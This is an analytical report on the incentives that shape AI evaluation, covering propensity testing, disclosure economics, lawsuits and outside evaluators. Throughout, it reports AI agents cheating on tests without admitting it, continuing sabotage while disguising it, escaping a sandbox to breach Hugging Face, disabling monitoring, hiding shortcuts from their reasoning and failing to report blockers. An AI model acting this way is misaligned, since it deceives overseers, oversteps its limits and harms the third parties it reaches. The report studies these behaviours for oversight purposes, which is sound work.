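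The institute also tested two simple ways to catch cheating. The first was to ask the models whether they had done anything suspicious, but they didn't reliably admit it, and they described their cheating as wrong less than half the time. Some may have misunderstood the rules. The second was to read the models' written reasoning, but they often cheated without mentioning it there. In other cases, a model considered whether an action would be cheating and then took it anyway.

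Like CAISI, UK AISI needs to catch cheating to keep its capability scores accurate, so it checks transcripts by hand. The sabotage studies are stronger evidence than these checks that a security mandate can accommodate propensity testing, because AISI didn't need them to validate a capability score. AISI went further in November with *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (2026), which found that the model often carried out attacks in the test even though it called them harmful when questioned separately.

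### Persuasion as a security risk

UK AISI has also continued to study how AI affects people's opinions. Its *How do AI models persuade?* describes three experiments that tested 19 models on more than 76,000 participants. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four later experiments comparing AI with skilled humans, with 18,978 conversations and 6,923 people. Five of the paper's eight researchers work at AISI, and three of those five are also at Oxford.

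In the first experiment, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with an AI model or a human persuader, and rated it again. A control group chatted with an AI model about a non-political topic. The human persuaders ranged from ordinary members of the public to debaters who had reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition. The debaters chose the policies, spent an average of eight paid hours preparing and competed for a top prize of £1,000. In a second experiment, 43 of them returned after practising against the AI that had beaten them. The table shows how far each group shifted opinion compared with the control, and how much further AI shifted it.

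| Human persuaders | Number | Shift in opinion (points) | AI's additional shift (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary members of the public | 132 | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Best performers in a persuasion tournament | 87 | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 56 | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 43 | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The advantage seems to come from the amount of information AI can deliver. Its replies averaged 294 words and began almost at once, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. When limited to human speed and length, AI did no better than the coached debaters. In the final experiment, where people could give real money to Save the Children, AI was more than three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising donations.

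This is mainly a capability evaluation, because the researchers instructed the models to persuade and gave them the strategy that had worked best in earlier research. But it measured effects on thousands of people, which makes it more informative about society than a hacking test. It also fits the 2025 remit fairly easily. Kyle had said that the institute would protect citizens from people who use AI against Britain's "institutions, democratic values, and way of life", and a covert political campaign could use AI in that way.

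### What allowed AISI to study behaviour

The wording of AISI's remit probably helped. At the end of his letter to Onwurah, Kyle cited a warning in the International AI Safety Report that risks may come from the models themselves as well as from people who misuse them, and said the country must not ignore these risks. That passage gives AISI a reason to study sabotage when no human adversary is involved. CAISI's mandate has no similar passage about American models. Bias had no such protection because Kyle had excluded it by name.

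The institute also had suitable staff and access to suitable tools. It employs researchers in persuasion and alignment as well as specialists in hacking and weapons. Some hold university posts, and academics usually want to publish, which may be one reason AISI's behaviour studies reach the public. AISI built its sabotage tests on Petri, an open-source program for auditing language models.

Much of this work required access from developers, and an evaluator that relies on their cooperation learns most about the most cooperative ones. Anthropic gave AISI pre-release versions of Mythos Preview and Opus 4.7 for the sabotage tests. In the cheating study, AISI couldn't analyse the reasoning of GPT-5.4 or GPT-5.5 because it didn't have full access to it. All four models in the 297-scenario study came from Anthropic, so the study doesn't compare them with other companies' models.

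Access can't be the whole explanation, however, because CAISI has also tested dozens of unreleased models. It also has enough technical skill to find cheating in its own logs. The clearest differences between the two institutes are their instructions and how much they publish about American models. Two institutes are too few to show which difference matters more, and CAISI may have studied sabotage without announcing it.

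AISI's record shows that a government body with a security mandate can publish unflattering findings about a developer's models even when the government has close ties to that developer. When Kyle renamed the institute, the government also announced an agreement with Anthropic to use AI in public services and help the economy grow. AISI still published its finding that when Anthropic's Mythos Preview continued sabotage, it often disguised what it was doing.

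## The reputational and legal cost of unfavourable findings

AISI doesn't sell Claude Mythos Preview, so it didn't risk losing customers by reporting that the model sometimes continued another agent's sabotage. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have more at stake when they test their own models. According to premise 3, findings on propensity and societal impact embarrass them or get them into legal and political trouble. A developer that fears such a finding can keep it private or avoid producing it. Economists have studied withholding since the early 1980s, and their earliest models imply that it shouldn't work.

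### When silence looks like bad news

Sanford Grossman's *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* (1981) and Paul Milgrom's *Good News and Bad News* (1981) each showed why a seller may be unable to hide poor quality. To apply their argument to AI, suppose every developer tests its model's honesty and gets a score from 0 to 100, with all scores equally likely. Any developer can prove its score. Buyers know that every developer has run the test, and they pay more for a model they expect to be more honest.

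If every developer stayed silent, buyers would assume that each model had the average score, 50. Every developer above 50 would then gain by publishing. Buyers would infer that the silent developers were all below 50 and assume an average of 25. That gives developers between 25 and 50 a reason to publish, which lowers the assumed score of the rest to 12.5. This continues until every developer with a score above zero has a reason to publish. Buyers therefore assume that a silent developer scored zero, so hiding a result achieves nothing.

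Ronald Dye showed in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information* (1985) that this argument fails when buyers can't tell whether a silent company has anything to disclose. Suppose each developer has a test result with probability $p$ and otherwise has none. Developers that do have one withhold it if it is below some score $t$. Buyers who meet a silent developer then expect a score of

$$\frac{(1-p)\cdot 50 + p\cdot\frac{t}{100}\cdot\frac{t}{2}}{(1-p) + p\cdot\frac{t}{100}}.$$

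Developers without a result average 50. Those hiding one make up $t/100$ of the developers that tested, and they average $t/2$. A developer that scored exactly $t$ does equally well by publishing or staying silent, so the whole expression must equal $t$. Solving for $t$ gives

$$t = 100\cdot\frac{\sqrt{1-p}}{1+\sqrt{1-p}}.$$

| Share of developers that have a result | Score below which they withhold it |
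|---|---|
| 10% | 49 |
| 50% | 41 |
| 90% | 24 |
| 99% | 9 |
| 100% | 0 |

If half of the developers have run the test, those that scored under 41 can withhold their results, because buyers can't distinguish them from developers that never ran it. The threshold falls to zero only when buyers are sure that every developer has a result, as Grossman and Milgrom predicted.

Silence should therefore hurt a developer more on some tests than on others. Nobody would believe that a leading developer had released a coding agent without measuring how well it codes, so a missing score on a well-known coding benchmark looks suspicious. Buyers don't expect developers to have tested energy use or the treatment of data workers in the same way. Readers of the release reports that Reuel and colleagues scored couldn't tell whether a test had never been run or its result had been withheld, as in Dye's model.

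Grossman and Milgrom's argument also requires that buyers care about the result and can check it. A customer can rerun a public maths benchmark, but can't check an internal study of how often agents deceive the developer's staff. Most customers also have no reason to care how much electricity training used.

Dye's model assumes that having a result is a matter of luck and that a company can safely withhold a bad one. AI developers, however, decide which tests to run, and a court or regulator can force them to hand over their files. They therefore have a reason not to run tests that might produce bad results.

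### What a test is worth to the developer

An example with invented figures shows how this could affect the choice of tests. Suppose a developer has time for one more. A capability test has an 80% chance of producing a score worth publishing, which would bring the company a gain of 10. The company can withhold a poor score at no cost, so the test is worth

$$0.8\times 10 + 0.2\times 0 = 8.$$

A propensity test has a 70% chance of a reassuring result, which would bring a gain of 2. It also has a 30% chance of revealing a fault, and that finding costs the company 8 if a court obtains it. Assuming that a court does, the test is worth

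$$0.7\times 2 - 0.3\times 8 = -1.$$

On these figures, the company would pay to avoid learning the result of the propensity test. But finding a fault also lets the company fix it. If a fix is worth $F$, the propensity test is worth $-1 + 0.3F$, which is positive when $F$ is more than about 3.3. The company would still choose the capability test unless $F$ were more than 30.

The propensity test's negative value depends heavily on the legal assumption. If a court obtains the finding only with probability $q$, the test is worth $1.4 - 2.4q$ before any fix, which is positive whenever $q$ is below about 58%. Presumably few internal test results reach a court, so a propensity test would usually be worth running unless the possible cost were much higher than 8. The capability test may also be overvalued, because a missing score on a famous benchmark would do some harm, though developers have hundreds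 of less famous benchmarks to choose from.

An evaluator following considered priorities would ignore the 10, the 2 and the 8, since all three are its own gains and losses. Fixing a fault that harms people who aren't customers might be worth 50 to society but only 1 to the developer.

### What developers told interviewers

Reuel and colleagues interviewed ten people in autumn 2025 about why developers report so little on social impact. Some of the answers fit premise 3 closely. A model designer at an American company said bias wasn't a priority: "Given the current political climate [...] it's something we downplay." A Canadian who develops evaluations for a company said that firms report nothing on the environment because the topic is now sensitive and they fear looking bad. The designer said evaluations often run only if they help sell the product, affect business metrics, "or if regulation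 forces us".

These statements are unusually frank, but there are few of them. Only five of the ten interviewees worked at for-profit companies, and one person made both the remarks about politics and those about regulation. The researchers recruited interviewees through their own contacts and those contacts' recommendations. They also prompted the answers to some extent. Interviewers were instructed to show the charts of declining reporting before asking for explanations, and the question about barriers in the interview guide included "legal risk" and "reputational/investor harm" as examples, alongside time and resources. The interviews show that some people in the industry recognise these pressures, but not how common or strong the pressures are.

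Other interviewees gave less suspicious reasons. One, who evaluates models at a French company, said that most kinds of social impact lack meaningful tests and that new ones take time to design. Another, at a non-profit, mentioned a shortage of researchers.

Fear of embarrassment can also lead to more testing. A university researcher told the interviewers that companies that worry about their reputation concentrate on toxic output, because it is already part of how they manage corporate risk. The American designer said that companies, especially OpenAI and Anthropic, evaluate sensitive content very intensively. Sensitive content was also the best-covered dimension in the release reports.

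A likely explanation is that some faults come to light whether or not the developer looks for them. If a chatbot praises a massacre, users will post screenshots, so the developer benefits from finding the problem first. But if a developer never calculates how much electricity it used to train a model, outsiders probably can't either. Concern for reputation would then give developers a reason to test for faults the public will notice anyway, and to avoid tests where their own result would be the only evidence.

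### The Hugging Face break-in and California's lawsuit

The July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, became known partly because the victim was outside OpenAI. OpenAI's agents escaped from a hacking benchmark's sandbox, an environment meant to be isolated from other systems, and used stolen login details and a previously unknown security flaw to reach Hugging Face's servers. OpenAI announced the incident on 21 July.

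California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, began investigating after the attack and sued OpenAI on 16 November. According to *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026), Bonta makes two main accusations. The first is that OpenAI endangered the public by knowingly developing advanced models without the necessary safeguards, which he calls a public nuisance under state law. The second is that its promises about safety and security were deceptive. He wants a judge to make OpenAI change its practices and give up any profits from the risky ones.

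Bonta supports his case with two of OpenAI's own findings. In early October, OpenAI reported that agents working inside the company had been able to suppress alerts from its monitoring systems and switch monitoring off. A month later, it published research showing that models become harder to supervise as they become more capable. Lawyers at any AI company could reasonably conclude that publishing a finding about a model's behaviour helps future plaintiffs.

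But OpenAI published these findings after Bonta had started investigating, when a company that put legal caution first would have waited. OpenAI may have judged that openness would help its defence, since its spokesman, Drew Pusateri, answered the lawsuit partly by pointing to the detailed technical and independent reports it had released. He also objected that the suit singles out OpenAI for a problem that every major AI company has identified. It is too early to tell whether a court will count the reports for or against the company.

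The break-in also fits premise 3 poorly because it happened during a capability test. According to AFP's *California Sues OpenAI Over Hugging Face Hack* (2026), the suit alleges that OpenAI both developed and tested its technology without the safeguards "necessary to adequately protect the public". A developer that wanted to stay out of court might run fewer hacking tests, or at least isolate them better. Anthropic also had to withdraw its two most advanced models in June because officials worried about what the models could do. In the invented example, a 2% chance of an incident that costs 100 would reduce the value of the capability test from 8 to 6.

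Bonta's complaint, however, is about how OpenAI's models behave, rather than a high hacking score. He says that they fail to follow instructions, cheat, and try to deceive the systems that monitor them. The capability test created the danger, but the facts that damage OpenAI are about what its agents did without being told to. With more propensity testing beforehand, the company might have learned that its agents would leave the sandbox. The lawsuit therefore gives developers reason to look for findings about behaviour as well as to fear them.

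### Federal demands for documents

On 14 October the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, sent Anthropic and OpenAI civil investigative demands, which work like subpoenas. *The FTC demanded documents from AI giants over recent safety incidents* (Curi, 2026) reports that each demand ran to more than 50 pages. It cites a source who said the agency wanted marketing materials and documents on security incidents, safeguards and privacy policies. The same day, a group of state attorneys general sued OpenAI, alleging that it had misled users, including children, about the safety of its chatbot.

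The FTC can act against unfair or deceptive practices. Its investigators can use marketing materials and incident records to compare what a company told customers with what it knew. A bad test result does the most legal harm when it contradicts an advertisement. A company can reduce that risk by publishing the result, making more modest claims or never running the test. Publishing the result or making more modest claims would leave the public better informed, while skipping the test would keep everyone, including the developer, from learning the result.

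Curi (2026) reports in *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* that the FTC demanded testimony from Anthropic's executives on 26 October, the day the company was pitching its planned share sale to investors. Anthropic has said the investigation could bring significant costs and changes to how it designs its models. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *FTC subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic over rogue AI safety incidents* that OpenAI said it would "engage constructively".

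The FTC hasn't accused either company of breaking the law, and its demands came after real incidents. The demands are therefore better evidence that misbehaving models harm their developers than that testing for misbehaviour does. But the agency also planned to send demands to other AI organisations. If those organisations include outside testers, a developer couldn't keep a damaging result from investigators by having someone else run the tests.

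### Meta's research on its own users

The lawsuits against Meta show more directly what can happen to a company that studies its effect on people. The research at issue was close to a societal impact evaluation, though of social media rather than AI models. In *Meta buried 'causal' evidence of social media harm, US court filings allege*, Horwitz (2025) describes Project Mercury, a 2020 study in which Meta and the survey company Nielsen examined the effects of quitting Facebook and Instagram. According to internal documents quoted in the filings, people who stopped using Facebook for a week reported less depression, anxiety and loneliness, and compared themselves less with others.

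The school districts suing Meta allege that the company then called off further work and dismissed the result as tainted by the "existing media narrative" about the company. Staff privately told Nick Clegg, then head of global public policy, that the conclusions were valid. One employee worried that keeping quiet would be like tobacco companies hiding what they knew about cigarettes. The districts also say that Meta told Congress it couldn't quantify whether its products harmed teenage girls.

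Meta's spokesman, Andy Stone, replied that the company had stopped the study because its method was flawed, and that the plaintiffs had picked misleading quotations. The method may well have had problems. For example, people who give up Facebook know it, and may report feeling better because they expect to. That would be a good reason to run a better study, but the filings allege that Meta didn't pursue the question. When Horwitz wrote, the underlying documents were still secret, so outsiders couldn't check either account.

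A separate case in Washington, D.C., produced stronger evidence that lawyers intervened in research because of litigation. Judge Yvonne Williams of the D.C. Superior Court read four internal Meta documents and described them in her October 2025 *Order Granting the District's Opposed Motion for an Order Finding No Privilege*. The documents date from November 2022 to July 2023, when Meta already faced a large federal lawsuit over teenagers' mental health. In two of them, researchers passed on lawyers' advice to remove material showing that Meta knew how vulnerable teenagers are at their stage of development, because government investigators could use it. A third described lawyers' efforts to block or redesign research on harm to teenagers' mental health. The fourth concerned a presentation for executives about teenagers' exposure to harmful content.

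Williams ordered Meta to hand over the documents. Conversations between a client and a lawyer are normally confidential, but not when the client is seeking help with a crime, fraud or similar misconduct. She found probable cause to believe that Meta had followed the advice in order to obscure its liability, but said she wasn't deciding whether it had. Meta called the exchanges routine and appropriate, according to Bloomberg Law's *Meta Loses Bid to Block Internal Docs on Teen Mental Health*. Engadget's *Meta lawyers tried to block internal research showing teen harm, judge rules* reports that Meta also said "no research findings were deleted or destroyed".

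Judges in the federal case took a more favourable view of Meta. In January 2026 one ruled that the company hadn't sought to destroy evidence when it edited internal documents about young people (Yuan, 2026, *Meta didn't engage in evidence destruction in social media case*). In May a magistrate judge refused to apply the crime-fraud exception to an employee's exchanges with in-house lawyers, who had urged changes to a set of slides. *Judge rejects bid to pierce Meta privilege claims in social media MDL* (Daily Journal, 2026) reports that he nevertheless made Meta produce more versions of the slides. In July the appeal court left Williams's order in place, but it held only that she had made no "clear and indisputable error", according to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2026), which had supported Meta.

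The judges disagreed about whether the advice was improper, but for premise 3 that matters less than the fact that lawyers gave it. Both the D.C. order and the federal ruling in May describe lawyers pressing for changes to internal research or to slides, and Williams noted that Meta didn't dispute the contents of the documents in her case. Even if the advice was legal, it may have left Meta knowing less about its effect on teenagers.

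The research did become evidence. In March 2026 a Los Angeles jury found by 10 votes to 2 that Meta and YouTube knew their designs were dangerous and failed to warn users (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). Meta said it would appeal. Brian Boland, a former Facebook executive who testified in that trial and another in New Mexico, said the company's internal findings seemed to contradict its public image. *Meta's court losses spell potential trouble for AI research, consumer safety* (Vanian, 2026) quotes him and discusses how such research can become a liability.

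In June the judge in the federal case said that the states suing Meta could present evidence of what it "knew but didn't say", according to Daily Journal's *Meta loses bid to exclude internal evidence before August trial* (2026). Two months later Meta, which had revenue of $201 billion in 2025, agreed to pay $17 billion to settle claims by 47 states, according to Ortutay's *Meta reaches $17 billion settlement with states in landmark trial* (2026). The settlement is worth about one month of that revenue. Nobody can say how much of the settlement was due to the research, because the states also accused Meta of designing addictive features and collecting data on children under 13 without their parents' consent.

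An AI company could conclude from this that it should publish its findings, because much of the damage came from the gap between what Meta's researchers had found and what the company told the public. It could also conclude that it shouldn't hire such researchers in the first place. Rules against deception make hiding a result more dangerous, but they don't by themselves determine whether a company will publish its findings or avoid producing them. Reuel and colleagues suggest safe harbours, which would protect companies that report findings in good faith. In the invented example, a safe harbour would reduce the loss of 8 and make the propensity test more attractive.

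### OpenAI's economic research

A dispute at OpenAI involved similar pressure but no lawsuit. In *OpenAI Staffer Quits, Alleging Company's Economic Research Is Drifting Into AI Advocacy* (WIRED, December 2025), Maxwell Zeff cited four people close to the matter who said the company had become more reluctant to publish research on the economic harm AI could do, such as job losses. When the economist Tom Cunningham left OpenAI that September, he sent colleagues a parting message describing a tension between rigorous analysis and acting as the company's advocate.

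OpenAI rejected this account, saying that its economists study disruption as well as benefits and that their work had expanded since the company hired its first chief economist. Jason Kwon, its chief strategy officer, had told staff that the company should build solutions to difficult problems as well as publish research on them, because it is the one putting AI into the world.

Kwon's position is partly reasonable, since a company that only documented job losses would deserve criticism too. But a remedy for job losses would be hard to design without measuring them, and outside economists can't easily see how millions of people use ChatGPT. The allegation rests mainly on unnamed sources. A company can also have good reasons not to publish a weak study, and outsiders can't assess a study they haven't seen. The case therefore shows that some of the researchers felt pressure, but not that OpenAI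 suppressed a particular result.

### Ignorance as a legal risk

A company can't always avoid liability by not testing its products. In *Borel v. Fibreboard* (1973), a US appeals court held asbestos manufacturers to the knowledge of an expert in their field and said that they had a duty to test their products. It is less clear how that duty applies to AI models, but California is making a related argument. According to *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (Huo, 2026), the state says OpenAI's poor security practices made the attack on Hugging Face "entirely foreseeable". If a judge agrees, OpenAI couldn't excuse itself by saying that nobody there had expected the attack.

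Suppose, in the invented example, that the developer skips the propensity test and a fault the developer should have found costs it $N$ in court. The model has a 30% chance of having the fault, so skipping the test is worth $-0.3N$ instead of zero. Running the test is worth −1, so it becomes the better choice once $N$ is more than about 3.3, even if the developer never fixes anything.

In practice, a company's own documents probably put it at more legal risk than its ignorance does. A plaintiff can use an internal study to show a jury what the company knew. To show what it should have known, the plaintiff has to establish which tests a careful developer would have run and what they would have found. That is easier for a familiar danger, such as an agent escaping from a sandbox, than for privacy or the treatment of data workers, where Reuel and colleagues found that reliable methods are lacking.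 Courts therefore put the least pressure on developers to test where testing is least advanced. A developer will find it harder to defend skipping a particular test once most companies run it.

### Bad news that developers publish anyway

Developers do publish unfavourable findings about their own models, which suggests that the harm to them doesn't always outweigh the benefit. OpenAI reported that its agents had disabled monitoring, and Anthropic reported that Claude Opus 5.5 had the lowest refusal rate for malicious requests in its comparison. Google published an especially detailed example on 13 October 2026, the day before the FTC sent its demands to Anthropic and OpenAI.

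*Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* describes a training run in which Google accidentally penalised a model for writing about shortcuts in its reasoning. The penalty taught the model to be less open about what it was doing. The model openly discussed 61% fewer shortcuts, which would have looked like progress to anyone who read only the reasoning, but the share of shortcuts it took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

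Some readers will have found this alarming, and a plaintiff's lawyer could quote it. It also helped other developers, because the same mistake could make their monitoring less reliable. A company concerned only with its image could have left it out, since nobody outside Google would have known about the accident. According to Dye, this is the kind of result a company can most easily hide.

However, the disclosure probably did Google less harm than one would expect from the figures. It concerned a training error, not how often Google's product deceives customers, and Google used it to support its existing policy of not normally penalising what a model writes in its reasoning. Google could also fix the problem by removing the penalty, without making the model less useful to customers.

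Project Mercury's finding was much less convenient for Meta. If people feel better when they stop using Facebook, the obvious remedy is to use it less, but Meta makes its money from the time they spend there. An AI company would face the same problem if it found that its chatbot made some users lonelier by keeping them talking.

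## Outside evaluators, public rankings and disclosure laws

A developer can avoid an embarrassing finding by not running the test. It has less control when someone else pays for an evaluation, publishes the result or can compel the developer to test. If commercial and political pressures explain the tilt toward capability testing, that tilt should be smaller under those conditions.

Outside testing seems to remove some of the bias in capability scores. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) cites research in which third parties often obtained substantially lower scores than developers reported. It is less clear that outside evaluators are free to test for different things than developers do.

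### Who pays the outside evaluators

Developers ran about two thirds of the 519 evaluations covered in *Who Funds Frontier AI Evaluations?*, and outsiders took part in the other 166 or so. The same few organisations appear in several developers' system cards, and some receive money from developers they help evaluate. Most of the money comes from a small set of foundations, companies and governments, and it is more concentrated than would be expected by chance. The study covers only funding that organisations disclose, so it may have missed other ties.

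A small group of funders can tilt testing even if they have no wish to please developers. Curi (2026) reports in *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* that some evaluators have been attacked for close ties to effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out where money does the most good and that funds much AI safety research. A donor who worries mainly about human extinction would sensibly pay for tests of bioweapons skills and deception before tests of bias. These priorities may fit the donor's values, but they leave the same gap in tests of societal impact that developers leave.

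METR has tried to avoid the most obvious conflict of interest. Barnes, its founder, wrote that it had never accepted payment from leading AI companies for running evaluations, although it has to compete with them for staff. Donations can create a less direct tie. The commentary *Who Funds the Watchdogs* points out that Anthropic's seven co-founders have pledged to give away 80% of their wealth, perhaps $37.8 billion, and that they built their careers in the network that funds AI safety research. The co-founders haven't named recipients. If some of the money reaches evaluators, they could depend on the value of a company they test, even if that company never pays them.

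In December 2025 several evaluators founded the AI Evaluator Forum, whose independence standard, AEF-1, covers access to models, payment that depends on results, and when evaluators should step aside. Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, objects that the standard's employment check misses recent jobs, past consulting and pending job offers, and that donors may hold undisclosed stakes in AI companies. An evaluator could therefore meet the standard while hoping to be hired by the company under test. These objections concern gaps in the standard, and Bak-Coleman's main example is hypothetical, so they don't show that any evaluator has softened a report.

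Money also limits which behaviour outsiders can study. According to Hugging Face's *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* (2026), one public leaderboard spent about $40,000 on 21,730 agent runs, or $1.84 each. At that price, a tester would spend about $550 on the roughly 300 runs needed for a 95% chance of seeing a behaviour that occurs 1% of the time. For a behaviour that occurs once in 1,000 runs, the tester would need about 3,000 runs, at a cost of $5,500. Testing for that rarer behaviour in 25 scenarios on each of 20 models would cost about $2.8 million. Few charities can afford to look for rare tendencies, which matter most in models that run millions of times a day.

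Governments have more money than private evaluators, which *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) describes as typically specialised non-profits. UK AISI reports more than 100 technical staff and £66 million in annual funding, according to the same paper. But a government institute has to work within its mandate, and AISI's mandate excludes bias.

### What access lets evaluators test

Even a well-funded evaluator needs access to the model. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (2026) observes that developers either agree to an outside evaluation or commission one and pay for it, and control the terms in both cases. An evaluator that wants early access to the next model therefore has a reason not to annoy the company, and could soften its report. Bak-Coleman argues that AEF-1 offers no solution to this problem. A conflict-of-interest form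 can record past payments, but not a developer's later decision to withhold access.

Relying on developers for access can also narrow what outside evaluators test. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) describes outside evaluations as additional evidence for claims about "critical capabilities and safety mitigations". An evaluator invited to check those claims would test how well a model hacks and whether its safeguards hold. Even an evaluator with independent staff would have little occasion to measure flattery or bias.

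OpenAI has done more than that description suggests. AISI and Apollo Research each ran an alignment test for the GPT-6 Astra system card, and OpenAI brought in METR to investigate the Hugging Face break-in. Huo (2026) reports in *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* that OpenAI and Anthropic are both expanding their work with outside evaluators. Companies that cared only about avoiding bad news would presumably reduce that work, at least until a law or a customer required it.

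Outside evaluators need deeper access to study a model's behaviour than to run most capability tests. With safeguards off and enough computing time, an outsider can measure hacking skill by giving the model a network to attack. To find out how often agents evade monitoring inside an AI company, the outsider needs the company's logs, the models' private reasoning and someone who can explain both. Apollo Research (2026) notes that companies that give evaluators access before release do so voluntarily. A company can therefore allow a hacking test, refuse to share the logs and still announce that independent experts examined the model.

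### Three dismissals at OpenAI

Outside evaluators need somebody to explain the logs, which makes a dispute at OpenAI relevant to all of them. On 1 October 2026 The Wall Street Journal reported that the company had dismissed three safety researchers, later named as Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. They had allegedly shared confidential information with an outside AI safety organisation. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Parts Ways With Three Safety Researchers Over Alleged Leak, WSJ Reports* (2026) quotes OpenAI's statement that they "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures". The company didn't identify the information or the organisation.

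The researchers gave their account in a letter to OpenAI's safety oversight groups and in posts on X. ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) reports that, according to Korbak, OpenAI told him it fired him for how he had communicated with METR, though he said talking to METR was his job. Balesni had been working with other companies on keeping AI systems possible to monitor, and the letter said he had taken care to remove sensitive details before sharing material. He believes OpenAI fired all three for putting safety ahead of its near-term interests. OpenAI replied that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out" and that it can't do its work without a high degree of trust.

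Both accounts could be largely true. Talking to METR may have been Korbak's job, and he may still have broken a rule about how to do it. Without knowing what the three shared, outsiders can't judge whether OpenAI treated them fairly. The dismissals also didn't stop METR from publishing its findings on the break-in, because it had already done so in late August.

Whatever OpenAI's reasons were, the dismissals could still affect the next investigation. Employees who saw colleagues lose their jobs in a dispute involving an evaluator may answer an evaluator's questions more cautiously. The three wrote that they feared the company's communications about the case had discouraged open disagreement on safety. Cautious answers would matter little in a test of hacking skill, but they could ruin an inquiry into why agents did something nobody had asked for.

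### Findings without a documented response

Even a well-funded evaluator with full access can't make a developer act. In the Belfer Center's *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?*, Casper and colleagues (2026) collected 1,120 findings about leading models from 449 reports that government institutes, academics and evaluation organisations published between March 2023 and August 2026. They classed 179 of the findings as adverse and meeting their criteria for significant risk. For 154 of these (86%), they found no public record of a specific and proportionate response by the company.

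The 154 would include findings that a developer addressed quietly or without crediting the evaluator, so the share that companies ignored is probably lower. But a customer can't distinguish a quiet fix from no fix, and neither can a rival evaluator deciding whether the problem needs more work. Governments also did little about the findings. Casper and colleagues documented some use in policy for 40 of 211 adverse findings, and binding action in only one case.

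### Gray Swan's ranking of cheating

A public ranking puts pressure on a developer even if the developer hasn't agreed to be ranked. The security company Gray Swan launched its Frontier Hazard Tracker on 1 December 2026. The company runs new releases through its own benchmarks and promises to publish every result, which would prevent it from disclosing results selectively.

The cheating benchmark covers 20 models. Faisal reports that it has 25 scenarios in 11 simulated environments, with five repeats of each variant. An agent cheats if it tampers with the scorer, reaches the goal in a way that defeats its purpose or crosses a boundary it should have respected. Cheating rates run from 0.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra to 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash, and OpenAI and Anthropic made the seven best-scoring models.

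Differences of that size are unlikely to be due to chance, but small ones could easily be. GPT-6.2 Sol cheated in 1.1% of runs, and reliably distinguishing that rate from 0.8% would take more than 10,000 runs of each model. Models from the same company can also differ widely. Google's Gemini 4 Neon cheated in 8.0% of runs and its Gemini 4 Hydrogen in 18.6%, so a buyer can infer little about a model's behaviour from the developer's name alone.

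The argument for such a ranking is that it makes good behaviour a selling point, because buyers can compare models on cheating as they already do on capability. The press reported the results much as it reports capability rankings. The headline of Cawley (2026), in *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems*, names OpenAI and Anthropic as the makers of models that are far less likely to cheat.

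Without the ranking, buyers couldn't have known whether Google had measured Gemini 3.8 Flash's cheating and withheld the result or had never measured it, as in Dye's model of disclosure. Once an outsider publishes the 62.8% figure, neither withholding the result nor skipping the measurement protects the company.

Critics can object that developers will train for the score, as some did for Chatbot Arena. Gray Swan keeps its test items private, but a developer that knows the general idea can write thousands of similar scenarios, and a model trained on them could learn to behave well only in situations like Gray Swan's. Cotra (2026) writes in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that it is already hard to tell whether companies' training has simply taught models to game alignment benchmarks.

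GPT-6.2 Astra shows why one good score isn't enough to judge a model. In two of OpenAI's own tests, it failed more often than its predecessor to mention obstacles that had blocked its work, such as a missing file. An agent that rarely cheats but doesn't report a missing file can still leave its user with unfinished work that looks complete. The OpenAI system card covers this behaviour in a section called "Blocker Deception". The card also records that the model showed more signs of knowing it was being evaluated, a finding that Mowshowitz discusses.

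None of this means that OpenAI trained for the ranking, which was published two weeks after the model was released. The first results are probably the most trustworthy the tracker will produce. Later results will need to be checked against outside evidence, such as AISI's cheating tests or records of real coding sessions. If the cheating rates Gray Swan reports fell while cheating in real use stayed the same, developers would probably have trained for the score. If both fell, the training would have done what customers want, whatever the developer's motive.

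Companies that rank models can have conflicts of interest too. *Peeking Behind Closed Doors* (2025) describes how Scale AI, a data company, ranked models from OpenAI and Cohere while both were its customers. It suggests that such firms should separate their ranking work from their data business and declare their financial interests. Gray Swan publishes an independence policy. Its changelog for 2 December also lists a "Meta credit" on the cheating benchmark, without describing what Meta contributed.

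The tracker does cover some of the tendencies that developers have the least commercial reason to test. Besides cheating, it measures flattery and dark patterns, which are tricks that steer users into choices they wouldn't otherwise make. Gemini 4 Hydrogen scored 17.0% on flattery and 30.7% on dark patterns. The tracker's nine risk areas include bias, but not energy use or the treatment of data workers.

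### What the laws require

Rankings and voluntary evaluations can't compel a company to hand over records. *Why AI Evaluation Regimes are bad* argues that outside evaluation has helped AI companies, partly because outsiders have to prove danger when the companies should have to prove safety. A comment on it replies that existing evaluators make a binding law easier to pass, since legislators then only have to make cooperation compulsory. Three US states and the European Union have partly done this. The table sorts the main duties in their four instruments.

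| Instrument | Capability | Propensity | Societal impact |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | Thresholds for dangerous capabilities, with safeguards tied to them | Risk that a model evades oversight inside the company; incidents of serious deception | None |
| New York, RAISE Act | As in California | As in California | None |
| Illinois, SB 315 | As in California, plus an annual audit of compliance | As in California, plus the same audit | None |
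| EU code of practice | Capabilities as a source of systemic risk | Propensities as a source of systemic risk, including bias | Harmful manipulation; other serious risks to rights and society; energy use, documented for regulators |

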